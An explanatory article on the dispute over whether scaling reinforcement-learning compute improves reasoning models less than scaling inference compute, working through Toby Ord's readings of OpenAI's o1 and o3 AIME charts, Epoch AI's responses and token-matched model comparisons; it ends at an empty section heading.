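# Does scaling reinforcement learning buy less than scaling inference? The dispute over OpenAI's o1 and o3 compute charts

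## Two ways to spend compute on a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, and competitors such as Anthropic and xAI soon had their own. A developer with spare computing power ("compute") can use it to train such a model further by reinforcement learning, or to let the finished model think for longer each time someone uses it. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued that a tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning improves a model only about half as much as a tenfold increase in compute for longer thinking, and that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to keep scaling up. Other analysts looked at the same evidence and were less sure. The answer matters for how fast AI is likely to improve and how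 much each use of it will cost.

### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Pre-training took most of the compute that went into the models of the early 2020s. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025) puts the pre-training of the models in question at around 10²⁵ FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

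Reinforcement learning, or RL, comes afterwards. The kind at issue here needs tasks whose answers a computer program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem, usually many times, and the program marks each attempt right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make text like that in the successful attempts more likely and text like that in the failures less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, as long as it produces good reasoning often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it. In its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that the model learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was not working.

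The chain of thought is the text that the model writes between reading the question and giving the answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, each of which takes a similar amount of arithmetic to produce, so the number of tokens is a usable measure of how much compute an answer took. A chain thirty times as long takes very roughly thirty times as much compute.

The dispute is about how RL compute and inference compute compare. RL compute is the computation the developer uses for reinforcement learning after pre-training. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model each time somebody uses it. It can be increased in several ways, such as letting the model write a longer chain of thought, or having it answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. The argument over Ord's essays mostly concerns longer chains, so "inference compute" here mainly means the number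 of tokens the model writes while thinking. The "base model" is the model that reinforcement learning started from, even if its developer had already tuned it for ordinary conversation.

### AIME and pass@1

Much of the evidence comes from one school mathematics contest, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can easily mark it.

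The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME exams by this measure, or 11.1 problems out of 15. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without the reasoning training, averaged 12%. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the majority answer, the score rose to 83%. Using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Only the first of o1's three scores is pass@1, but all three come from the same trained weights, so readers need to know how much inference compute produced a score.

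Each AIME exam has 15 problems, so one problem is worth almost seven percentage points. This is one reason to be careful about reading exact slopes off a chart of AIME results.

### Paying once and paying every time

A developer pays for an RL run before the model goes on sale. Whether the model then answers a thousand questions or a trillion, that bill stays the same, and each additional customer spreads it more thinly. (The developer does have to pay again for the next model.)

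Longer thinking, by contrast, uses extra compute on every answer. If each answer takes thirty times as many tokens, the total extra compute grows with the number of customers, whereas an improvement in the weights can be reused with almost no extra compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an essay of 3 October 2025, Ord gives this difference as the reason for asking where the gains come from.

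Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), compares the choice to that of an employer, who can give staff more years of training or more time for each task. The analogy is good, but the benefit of extra time depends on training. Someone with no training in mathematics gains little from an extra afternoon with an AIME problem, and a base model often gains little from a longer chain of thought until reinforcement learning has taught it how to use one.

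### What a slope means on a logarithmic axis

OpenAI showed o1's improvement in two charts, one for each kind of compute. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances multiply the compute by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than add the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4), as on an ordinary axis. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100.

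People are more used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those of Moore's law, where a straight line means that the number of transistors on a chip is growing exponentially. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Forethought calls this a "log-x chart" and warns that its steady climb makes the underlying progress look better than it is.

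The slope of such a line is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. In a made-up example, two lines both start at a score of 20%, but one rises 15 points per tenfold increase and the other rises 30.

| Compute, as a multiple of the starting amount | Score on the line with slope 15 | Score on the line with slope 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% |
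| 100 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 65% | (110%) |
| 10,000 | 80% | |

The steeper line gets from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute. The shallower line has half the slope, so it needs four tenfold increases in compute instead of two. That squares the factor to 10,000 rather than doubling it to 200.

In symbols, a straight line on this kind of chart has the form

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

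where *b* is the slope. To gain *G* points, one has to multiply compute by 10^(*G*/*b*). Replace *b* with *b*/2 and the factor becomes 10^(2*G*/*b*), which is the old factor squared. So where the steep line needs a factor of 10, the shallow line needs 100; where the steep line needs 1,000, the shallow line needs a million. The penalty for the shallow slope therefore has no fixed size. It is a factor of 10 for a gain of 30 points and a factor of 100 for a gain of 60.

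The same arithmetic gives an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute, which is how much each must increase to produce the same gain. A tenfold increase adds 15 points on the shallow line, while the steep line needs an increase of only √10, or about 3.2 times, to add the same 15 points. If the shallow line is RL and the steep one is inference, then multiplying RL compute by ten gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by roughly three.

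The table includes an impossible score of 110% to show that a straight line on a log-x chart must eventually bend, since no model can solve more than all of the problems. The full curve is usually S-shaped. It is flat near the bottom, fairly straight from about 20% to 80%, and flat again as it approaches a ceiling that no amount of added compute would push it past. This ceiling can be well below 100%. A slope describes only the straight middle part, so two slopes are comparable only if both come from there.

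A change in the line's slope is different from a shift of the whole line. Suppose a new training method reaches every score with a fifth of the compute. The line moves left but its slope stays the same, so each further 15 points still takes ten times as much compute. The method reduces compute by the same factor at every score, whereas a steeper slope reduces it by a larger factor at higher scores. Forethought gives an old example from game-playing programs. Minimax, the standard method of searching through possible moves, needs compute that grows exponentially with how far ahead the program looks. Alpha-beta pruning, a refinement that skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move, halves the exponent, which would double the slope on a log-x chart.

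A slope on this axis also doesn't show the starting amount of compute. Ten times a tiny budget may still be tiny, so the starting amount matters as much as the slope to anyone paying for the compute.

### The three claims

Ord's case consists of three claims:

1. Scores rise about half as much for each tenfold increase in RL compute as for each tenfold increase in inference compute, so that matching the effect of 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more RL.
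2. Most of the improvement of reasoning models over their base models has come from longer thinking, and the smaller part from better performance at a given length.
3. RL has nearly reached the scale at which further large increases cost too much, so that most further gains from this way of training will have to come from still longer thinking.

The first claim, from the essay of 20 October 2025, is about the ratio of two slopes. The second, from the essay published two weeks earlier, is about how much reinforcement learning (RL) and longer thinking each contributed to a gain that has already happened. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 tokens per problem and scores 40%. After RL, it scores 50% when it writes 1,000 tokens and 80% when it writes 20,000. The first 10 points are the RL boost, the gain at an equal number of tokens. The other 30 points are the inference boost, the further gain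 from using more tokens, so longer thinking accounts for three quarters of the total. This division is a convention. Without RL, the model might not have benefited from writing 20,000 tokens, and Ord accepts that RL made the longer chains productive. But the division does show which part of the gain requires extra compute every time the model is used.

The third claim is a forecast, and its wording has changed slightly. In the original essay, Ord expected that scaling RL by another factor of ten would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford preprint version written in November 2025, allows for "another jump or two" from a factor of 10 or 100. In February 2026, answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord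 predicted appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. Ord also guessed that adding compute would contribute about half as much to progress as it had before, but left open that some new way of using compute might turn up.

Two of the main replies appeared within a week of each other that same month. Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), written for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses what should count as inference scaling when models are also attempting bigger tasks. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, discusses the ratio of slopes and how long the extra cost of thinking lasts. Forecasters who estimate when AI will be able to automate skilled work have also joined the debate, partly because Ord's exchange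 rates, if they hold, would affect the dates they predict. Some of the most technical exchanges took place in the comments on the copy of *How Well Does RL Scale?* posted to the forum LessWrong, where Ord answered several objections.

Some of the three claims could be true while others are false. The first reasoning models could owe most of their improvement to longer thinking even if the next tenfold increase in RL helped just as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. The second claim would then be true and the first false. The slopes could also differ by exactly a factor of two, and the forecast would still fail if developers found the money for several more orders of magnitude of RL. Even if the two slopes were identical, the forecast could come true because developers ran out of chips, or of problems that a program can check, and RL scaling stalled.

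They also need different evidence. Measuring the ratio requires curves that show how scores change during training and during use. Measuring the share of past gains requires comparing a base model with the reasoning model made from it, at the same number of tokens. The forecast depends on budgets, on how large RL runs already are, and on whether a trend from 2024 and 2025 continues at levels of compute nobody had tried when Ord wrote.

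## What the o1 and o3 charts show

Ord's figure of 10,000 times more RL comes from a two-panel chart that OpenAI published on 12 September 2024 when it announced o1. Both panels are scatter plots of o1's pass@1 score on the AIME against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The left panel shows the compute OpenAI had used to train o1 by the time of each measurement, and the right panel shows the compute o1 used while answering. The dots climb fairly steadily from left to right in both.

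OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Ord complained about this in the Forethought essay of January 2025, which was mainly about the right panel. The essay pointed out that ordinary language models produce similar straight lines when researchers run them hundreds or thousands of times and keep the best answer. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than that, but could not tell from the chart by how much. At that point longer thinking looked more disappointing than training, but when Ord compared the two panels nine months later, training came out worse.

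### From half the slope to 10,000 times the compute

The comparison starts with the range of the axes, which Ord estimated at almost exactly two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, in both panels. A reader can count the powers of ten on a logarithmic axis even without numbers, because the small tick marks for 2, 3, 4 and so on get closer together before each power of ten and spread out again after it.

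In the right panel, o1's score rises from roughly 20% to roughly 80% as inference compute grows 100-fold, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. In the left panel, it rises from about 33% to about 66% as training compute grows 100-fold, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord calls the training slope almost exactly half the inference slope.

For the last step, Ord extrapolated the line in the left panel, which doesn't show a climb from 20% to 80%. At half the slope, that climb would take 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times.

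Ord's numbers are round, and because they end up in an exponent, the rounding noticeably changes the result. The table shows the same 60-point climb worked out from each reading, including one from a later chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3.

| Reading | Rise in score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Compute needed for 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 chart, thinking | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
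| o1 chart, RL | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o3 launch chart, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb, RL | 20% to 80% | 10,000 times | 15 | 10,000 times |

The three RL rows hardly differ for a single step, where ten times the RL compute has the same effect as 3.2 to 3.5 times the inference compute. The o1 ratio is even closer to two in log-odds, a scale that allows for the flattening of an S-curve near its ends. Over the whole range, the rows differ by more than a factor of two.

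A dot is also easy to misread by a few points, and three points is less than half a problem on a 15-problem exam. If each end of the left panel is off by three points and the true range is 30% to 69%, the slope is 19.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and the 60-point climb takes about 1,200 times the compute. If the true range is 36% to 63%, the slope is 13.5 points and the climb takes about 28,000 times the compute. The ratio of the slopes only varies between 1.5 and 2.2, so the estimate that RL's slope is about half of inference's is much safer than the estimate that the climb takes 10,000 times the RL compute.

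Other results give some support to the slope for thinking. Ord found about the same 30 points per tenfold increase for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another set of AIME problems. Several families of OpenAI models also rise at roughly that rate on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles that people find easy and language models found hard. But Ord adds that some combinations of model and test level off below 80%, and that others have a different slope, often a shallower one. Where the slope is shallower, RL compares better with thinking. The factor of two therefore depends on a slope for thinking that is common but not universal.

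By November 2025 Ord had a copy of the o1 chart that included relative compute values and major tick marks. The preprint version of his essay reproduces this copy, and the values and tick marks confirm that both panels span a factor of 100 in compute. In October, Ord had written that the right panel "almost certainly" showed a rise from 20% to 80%, but the preprint states this without the hedge.

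The source of the numbered copy is less clear. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but the preprint's reference list contains only a 2025a and a 2025b, which are the launch posts for o3 and GPT-5. The most likely source is OpenAI's February 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It has a figure with the same two comparisons, and the caption attributes the gains in competition mathematics to additional RL training and additional test-time compute. If this is the source, the numbers come from OpenAI and the width of the axes is no longer in doubt. However, the numbers are only multiples, so we know that the last dot represents about 100 times as much compute as the first, but not how much compute either represents.

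### The chart from the o3 launch

The left panel of the o1 chart covers a 100-fold range of training compute and about a third of the possible scores. A claim about a 10,000-fold increase is better checked against a chart that covers that range, such as the one OpenAI showed in its launch video for o3 in April 2025. That chart plots AIME scores against training compute, over three orders of magnitude for successive versions of o1 and one more for o3. Ord reads the scores as rising from about 26% to 88%, which is 62 points over four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord drew a line on the chart with the slope that the rule of thumb predicts, 15 points per tenfold increase, and the dots follow it.

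The second chart is better evidence for the figure of 10,000 than the first, because OpenAI measured the long climb and Ord no longer has to extrapolate from a shorter one. But it is not a fully independent check, because three of its four orders of magnitude cover o1's training again. If those dots come from the same run as the dots in the left panel of the first chart, much of the second chart repeats the first chart's measurements.

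The o3 chart also has no companion panel for inference, so calculating a ratio requires the RL slope from this chart and the inference slope from the o1 chart. Ord notes that the two charts use different versions of the AIME benchmark. The exam is harder in some years than others, and a set with many problems of middling difficulty will produce a steeper line than one in which half the problems are easy and half are nearly impossible. The resulting ratio, 30 divided by 15.5, is 1.9, which agrees well with the o1 chart, but some of the agreement could be luck.

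The chart also can't show how much of the rise from o1 to o3 came from RL. In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) described o3 as the product of an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and "inference-time reasoning". If the o3 dots used ten times as much thinking as the o1 dots, then by Ord's inference slope the extra thinking could account for as many as 30 points, about twice the chart's average rise per order of magnitude. Extra thinking can't explain the whole rise, because the curve must be flattening by 88%, and OpenAI also reports that o3 beats o1 at the same running time and cost.

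OpenAI changed more than the amount of compute between o1 and o3. It used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports tests of two versions of o3, the later of which had newer training data. A line from early o1 to finished o3 therefore shows the combined effect of more compute and everything else OpenAI had learned in the meantime. Isolating the effect of compute would require points from a single, unchanged training run. The other changes probably make RL look better than compute alone would, but Ord's line uses the whole rise.

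### What kind of compute the axis measures

The presenters of the o3 video did not explain the chart aloud, so viewers had to work out what its horizontal axis measured. If the axis included pre-training compute, viewers could learn little about RL from the slope. Josh You at Epoch AI concluded in May 2025 that the axis almost certainly shows only the compute for reasoning training.

You's main reason is that the version of o1 at the far left scored around 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. Leading models struggled with the test until late 2024, so a model with that little training in total would probably have done very badly on it. If o3's total was around the 10²⁵ FLOP that Ord gives for pre-training, a ten-thousandth of it would be roughly 10²¹. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, took about 3,000 times as much, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by You's estimate. You's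 other reason is that if the axis showed total compute, the o1 dots would have to be many separate models whose pre-training OpenAI had stopped at different points, which would be a strange thing to do. If it shows RL compute, they are just saved copies from a single training run.

The argument is convincing, but it isn't needed for the original o1 chart, because OpenAI's announcement uses "train-time compute" to explain what it means by more reinforcement learning.

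The dots that later worried Ord lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as pre-training results had for years. OpenAI made the same comparison in its launch post, and a chart in DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 shows accuracy rising with training in roughly the same way. OpenAI had also released o3 only four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. Josh You therefore expected the next few scale-ups to bring large improvements quickly, at least in mathematics and coding, until RL used as much compute as the largest training runs and could grow only as fast as they did.

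Both readings can be right. The straight line is a reason to expect the next tenfold increase in RL to help about as much as the last one did, which was You's question. Ord asked whether the same tenfold increase would have helped more if OpenAI had applied it to inference. Neither chart includes a line for pre-training, so the resemblance You saw between RL and pre-training is only in the shape of their curves. RL could follow the same kind of curve and still improve performance much less with each tenfold increase.

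How much the next tenfold increase would cost is something neither chart can settle, because the absolute amounts are unknown. You tried to estimate them from models whose developers had published more:

| Model | Developer | Estimated RL compute | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
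| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |

The largest figure is at least 6,000 times the smallest, yet You describes the benchmark scores of the Nvidia and Microsoft models as impressive too. These models scored well partly because Nvidia and Microsoft first trained them on chains of reasoning written by other reasoning models, which made them good before RL began. You's best guess was that RL for o1, and most likely o3, had used less compute than the largest training runs used in total, but not many orders of magnitude less.

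You also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts training compute. The figure might cover only the final training run, or it might include the experiments needed to find tasks and methods that worked. Leaving out half of the true compute at every dot would shift the line sideways without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the omitted share grew or shrank as training went on.

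Neither chart can also show the model before any RL, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. GPT-4o scored 12% on the 2024 AIME without reasoning training, and the o3 chart starts at about 26%. The tests differ, and GPT-4o may not be the model that o1 started from, but the first small amount of RL seems to have produced a substantial gain, which neither slope includes.

### How long each version was thinking

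Each dot in an RL chart is the score of one checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights that the developer saved during training. Neither chart shows how long OpenAI let the checkpoints think when scoring them. OpenAI states that it ran o1 at the maximum thinking setting for its benchmark results unless it specified otherwise. Even if that applies to the o1 chart, the setting only limits how long a model can think, and a partly trained model may stop long before the limit.

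This matters because answers tend to change length during training. In the LessWrong comments on the essay, Ord and a reader called Jacob discussed DeepSeek-R1, whose average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. DeepSeek had not tried to affect the length.

Suppose the length of o1's answers grew in proportion to the number of training steps. Each step would then use more compute than the one before, and total compute would grow with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute would allow ten times the steps, and by the end the model would write answers ten times as long. In the right panel, ten times as much thinking raises the score by 30 points, nearly as much as the entire 33-point rise in the left panel.

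On these assumptions, nearly all of the improvement in the RL panel would come from longer thinking, and about three points would come from better reasoning at a given length. This would also explain the factor of two, because each tenfold increase in RL compute would lengthen the answers by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) and so give half the gain of a tenfold increase in thinking.

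That is the extreme case, and it probably isn't what happened. Ord was wary of applying the R1 curve to the o1 chart, which plots compute on a logarithmic scale, whereas DeepSeek's chart plots steps. OpenAI may have held answer length fixed for every checkpoint, in which case no extra thinking is mixed in. The 30 points also come from a trained o1, and an early checkpoint might have gained less from a longer answer. And if RL did almost nothing except lengthen answers, o3 would be unlikely to beat o1 at equal cost. Still, longer answers probably account for some of the 16.5 points. Subtracting that part to show what RL does at a fixed length makes the slope shallower, so the true ratio is more than two.

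The same growth in length could also explain some of the shallow slope by making each training step use more compute. Ord and Jacob agreed that linear growth in length would halve a slope plotted against the logarithm of compute, even if the model learned as much from each step as before.

One complication with the right panel is that it describes a model OpenAI had already trained with RL. In an early reply to Ord on LessWrong, a commenter argued that the main reason to do RL is to raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping. The commenter asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by letting the version from before any RL think 100 times longer. Ord did not claim in his reply that it could.

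A little algebra shows what this does to an exchange rate. Write *r* for the number of orders of magnitude of RL and *t* for the number of orders of magnitude of thinking, and suppose that each makes the other more useful:

score = *a* + *b r* + *c t* + *d r t*.

The slope for RL is then *b* + *d t*, and the slope for thinking is *c* + *d r*, so each depends on the amount of the other. With the invented values *b* = 5, *c* = 10 and *d* = 5, four orders of magnitude of RL and two of thinking give an RL slope of 15 and a thinking slope of 30, as Ord found. With one order of magnitude of RL and two of thinking, both slopes are 15, so a tenfold increase in either would help equally. Even a perfectly measured ratio of two would therefore apply only to models with about as much RL training as o1. It wouldn't justify swapping 10,000 times the RL for 100 times the thinking in a model that has had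 hardly any RL.

### A few dots from one company

In February 2026 Epoch AI objected that Ord's data were limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, the slopes rested on few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Epoch AI advised taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt". It added that better training methods since o1 and o3 had probably made the RL slope steeper.

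The missing numbers matter much less now, because the numbered copy of the chart confirms the span that Ord inferred. The misreadings worked out above suggest that the small number of points is a fair objection to the 10,000 figure but a weaker one to the factor of two. The most serious problem is the hidden details, especially the length of thinking at each checkpoint.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference often seems a more efficient use of compute than more RL, at least on tasks a model can solve by thinking longer. It also suggests that Ord may have understated the benefit of inference, because the estimates mostly leave out methods such as generating many answers and choosing the best. Such methods had raised o1's AIME score well above its single-attempt result.

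Both charts cover school mathematics, where RL ought to work well, and Ord knew of no RL curves from OpenAI for any other test. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* comes closest, with a set of before-and-after results. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra RL on coding problems raised it to 1,807, and an elaborate procedure for generating many programs and picking the best raised it to 2,214. This use of inference added more than the extra RL did, but o3, with much more RL and none of the hand-built procedure, reached 2,724. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points. If a tenfold increase in RL had produced all of that gain, the slope would be 1.5 times as steep as the one on the AIME, but o3 differed from o1 in too many other ways to assume that. OpenAI gives no compute figures with these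 results, so they are not enough to calculate a slope for either kind of compute.

There is even less evidence about other developers. Ord argues that none of them can have been scaling RL notably better than OpenAI, since their reasoning models were roughly as good as OpenAI's. This inference is weak because two companies can reach the same score with very different amounts of RL, and outsiders did not know how much any of the leading American companies had used.

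The charts support a ratio close to two on AIME problems, for the models that OpenAI trained between o1 in 2024 and o3 in early 2025. The ratio might be somewhat higher for RL at a fixed length of thinking. The figure of 10,000 comes from compounding that ratio over a 60-point gain, and it could easily be several times too high or too low.

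## Comparing released models at equal thinking length

The o1 and o3 charts don't show how long each version of the model was thinking, which makes their RL slopes hard to interpret. Outsiders can measure this for released models by running them on a benchmark and counting the tokens they write. In the essay of 3 October 2025, Ord used such counts to work out how much of one reasoning model's improvement came from longer thinking.

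### Splitting Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement in two

Ord chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model, which can run with thinking switched off or with various limits on thinking. The base model was the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which many users call Sonnet 3.6. Epoch AI had already run both models on several benchmarks and recorded how many tokens they wrote on average.

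Ord first plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens on a logarithmic axis and found that they lay close to a straight line. The base model had a single point, slightly below that line. The vertical gap between this point and the line is the RL boost, and the remaining rise along the line to Sonnet 3.7's best score is the inference boost.

On MATH level 5, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions, the RL boost was 6 percentage points. Letting Sonnet 3.7 use chains of thought up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, so longer thinking accounted for 82% of the total gain. The other two benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME.

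| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Inference boost (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92% figure depends partly on using a straight line, although the true curve must bend. But Ord found that the inference boost stayed much larger with any S-shaped curve.

We can also express the RL boost as a saving in tokens. On MATH level 5, using 30 times the tokens raised the score by 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 6-point gain takes about twice the tokens, so RL let Sonnet 3.7 match its base with about half as many. On OTIS Mock AIME, where the slope is about 30 points per tenfold increase, the 4 points from RL are equivalent to only 1.4 times the tokens. The saving is larger on GPQA Diamond, where Sonnet 3.7 needed more than ten times the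 tokens to gain 15 points, so the 9 points from RL are equivalent to at least a fourfold increase.

The percentages in the last column also depend on how long Sonnet 3.7 was allowed to think. If it had stopped at three times the base model's length on MATH level 5, longer thinking would have added about 9 points, or 60% of the total gain. At ten times the length, the share would have been 76%. For any model with a fixed RL boost, the share attributed to longer thinking rises with the token limit, at least until more thinking stops improving the score.

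### Why Epoch AI's own analysts said half

Two months before Ord's essay, Anson Ho and Arden Berg used the same data and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Their article, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), measures progress in a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the older model's pre-training compute to match the reasoning model's score.

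To estimate how much pre-training compute reasoning was worth, they took a family of models with known pre-training compute and fitted an S-curve relating compute to score. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided it by the non-reasoning model's compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1's reasoning was worth about a ninefold increase in pre-training compute over GPT-4o. For Sonnet 3.7, their central estimate was about tenfold, within a range from 1 to 100.

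Ho and Berg split the gain into two steps, using Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off as the intermediate point. They credited training with the step from Sonnet 3.6 to that point, and inference with the step from there to the versions with thinking switched on. The two steps were about the same size on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain is a factor of ten, each step is a factor of about 3.2.

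This halfway point is imperfect because Sonnet 3.7 still reasons in its visible answer when its hidden thinking is off. Ho and Berg found that it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, which they give as one of several reasons to distrust the split. Ord puts the figure at about twice as many and counts the benefit of the extra tokens as a gain from inference.

This is enough to explain most of the disagreement. The table shows how much of the total gain would be attributed to training under each convention, assuming that Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off lies on Ord's straight line, two to three times further along than the base model, and that the extra thinking on GPQA Diamond is tenfold.

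| Benchmark | Training's share, comparing at equal length | Training's share, comparing with thinking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 18% | 34–44% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37% | 56–67% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 27–37% |

The right-hand column averages between 39% and 50%, which is close to "roughly even", although Ho and Berg used a different unit. The two analyses largely agree about what Sonnet 3.7 did but differ over how to attribute its longer visible answers. Ord's convention is better for working out what developers have to pay for at every use, because the extra tokens take compute whether or not the user can read them.

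### Was Sonnet 3.6 really the base?

Both analyses assume that Anthropic made Sonnet 3.7 by giving Sonnet 3.6 some reasoning training. Ho and Berg admit that this involves "reading some tea leaves". Their evidence is that Anthropic describes Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the preprint of his later essay, Ord says only that Sonnet 3.7 is "likely derived" from it.

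Ord argues that if Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model than Sonnet 3.6, the conclusion would only be stronger, because some of the apparent RL boost would have come from the better starting point. For example, if the true base model scored 3 points higher than Sonnet 3.6 on MATH level 5 at the same length, the RL boost would fall to 3 points and the share from longer thinking would rise to 90%.

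This is right, but the assumption could also be wrong in ways that favour RL. The true base may have written longer answers than Sonnet 3.6. If they were twice as long, the inference boost on MATH level 5 would shrink from 28 points to about 22. Anthropic may also have used some reinforcement learning on checkable tasks when it made Sonnet 3.6, so part of RL's effect would already be included in the base model's score. But these errors would have to be large to reverse the result. For RL to match thinking on MATH level 5, earlier RL would have to account for 22 points of Sonnet 3.6's score.

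A bigger weakness is that the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and other pairs are harder to use. Ho and Berg think it very possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. DeepSeek did say that it built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, but V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3's score already includes some of the benefit of reasoning training.

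Researchers who do their own RL don't have this problem. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, directly with RL and compared it with the original on 120 AIME problems. With both limited to 8,192 tokens, the original solved 10.0% of the problems on a single attempt and the trained version solved 19.3%.

Some of the 9.3-point gain must count as inference rather than RL boost in Ord's sense, because the two models had the same length limit but wrote different amounts. The trained model averaged 6,504 tokens and the original 3,248. If doubling the length helped this model as much as it helped Sonnet 3.7 on OTIS Mock AIME, that alone would add 9 points, almost the whole gain. It probably helped less, since a model that solves a tenth of the problems is on the flat lower part of the S-curve.

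Zhang and colleagues also found that the two parts are hard to separate. They had the original model write an answer, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the original's, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered about 90% of the gain and lengthened the answers to 6,217 tokens, although the original model still generated the other 96%. Even making the original model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did in this test, raised its score to 13.2%. A few different tokens early on seem to lead to reasoning that is both better and longer.

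### Stopping a model versus letting it finish

Results also depend on how researchers hold length equal. The simplest way is to cut every answer off at the same number of tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) did this to the answers of six reasoning models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Tight limits reduced accuracy substantially, but generally less for models with more concise reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared modes with and without thinking under shared limits on output, and the mode without thinking did better at every limit tested.

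A reasoning model can look worse by this standard than one that answers at once, because it may be cut off before it gives an answer. That matters to someone working within a hard limit, but the standard is a poor measure of what RL taught the model. Ord's comparison has less of this flaw because it uses Epoch AI's figures for the tokens that Sonnet 3.7 actually wrote at each setting.

Plotting the tokens models actually used also avoids mistaking a higher token limit for more thinking. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models at a medium setting used between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, only 7% to 20% of what they were allowed, so raising the limit could hardly have changed anything. Accuracy jumped when reasoning was switched on and then stayed nearly level, unlike Sonnet 3.7's steady climb.

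GPT-5.5, a more recent OpenAI model, also gained little accuracy from extra thinking on GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks Ord used. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that when the model went from high to extra-high effort, thinking rose from 76.7% to 85.5% of its cost. If the rest of the cost stayed the same, it was thinking about 1.8 times as much. The large inference boosts of early 2025 came on benchmarks where the base model scored far below the maximum, and they may not carry over to benchmarks that models have nearly mastered.

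### From o1 to o3 to GPT-5

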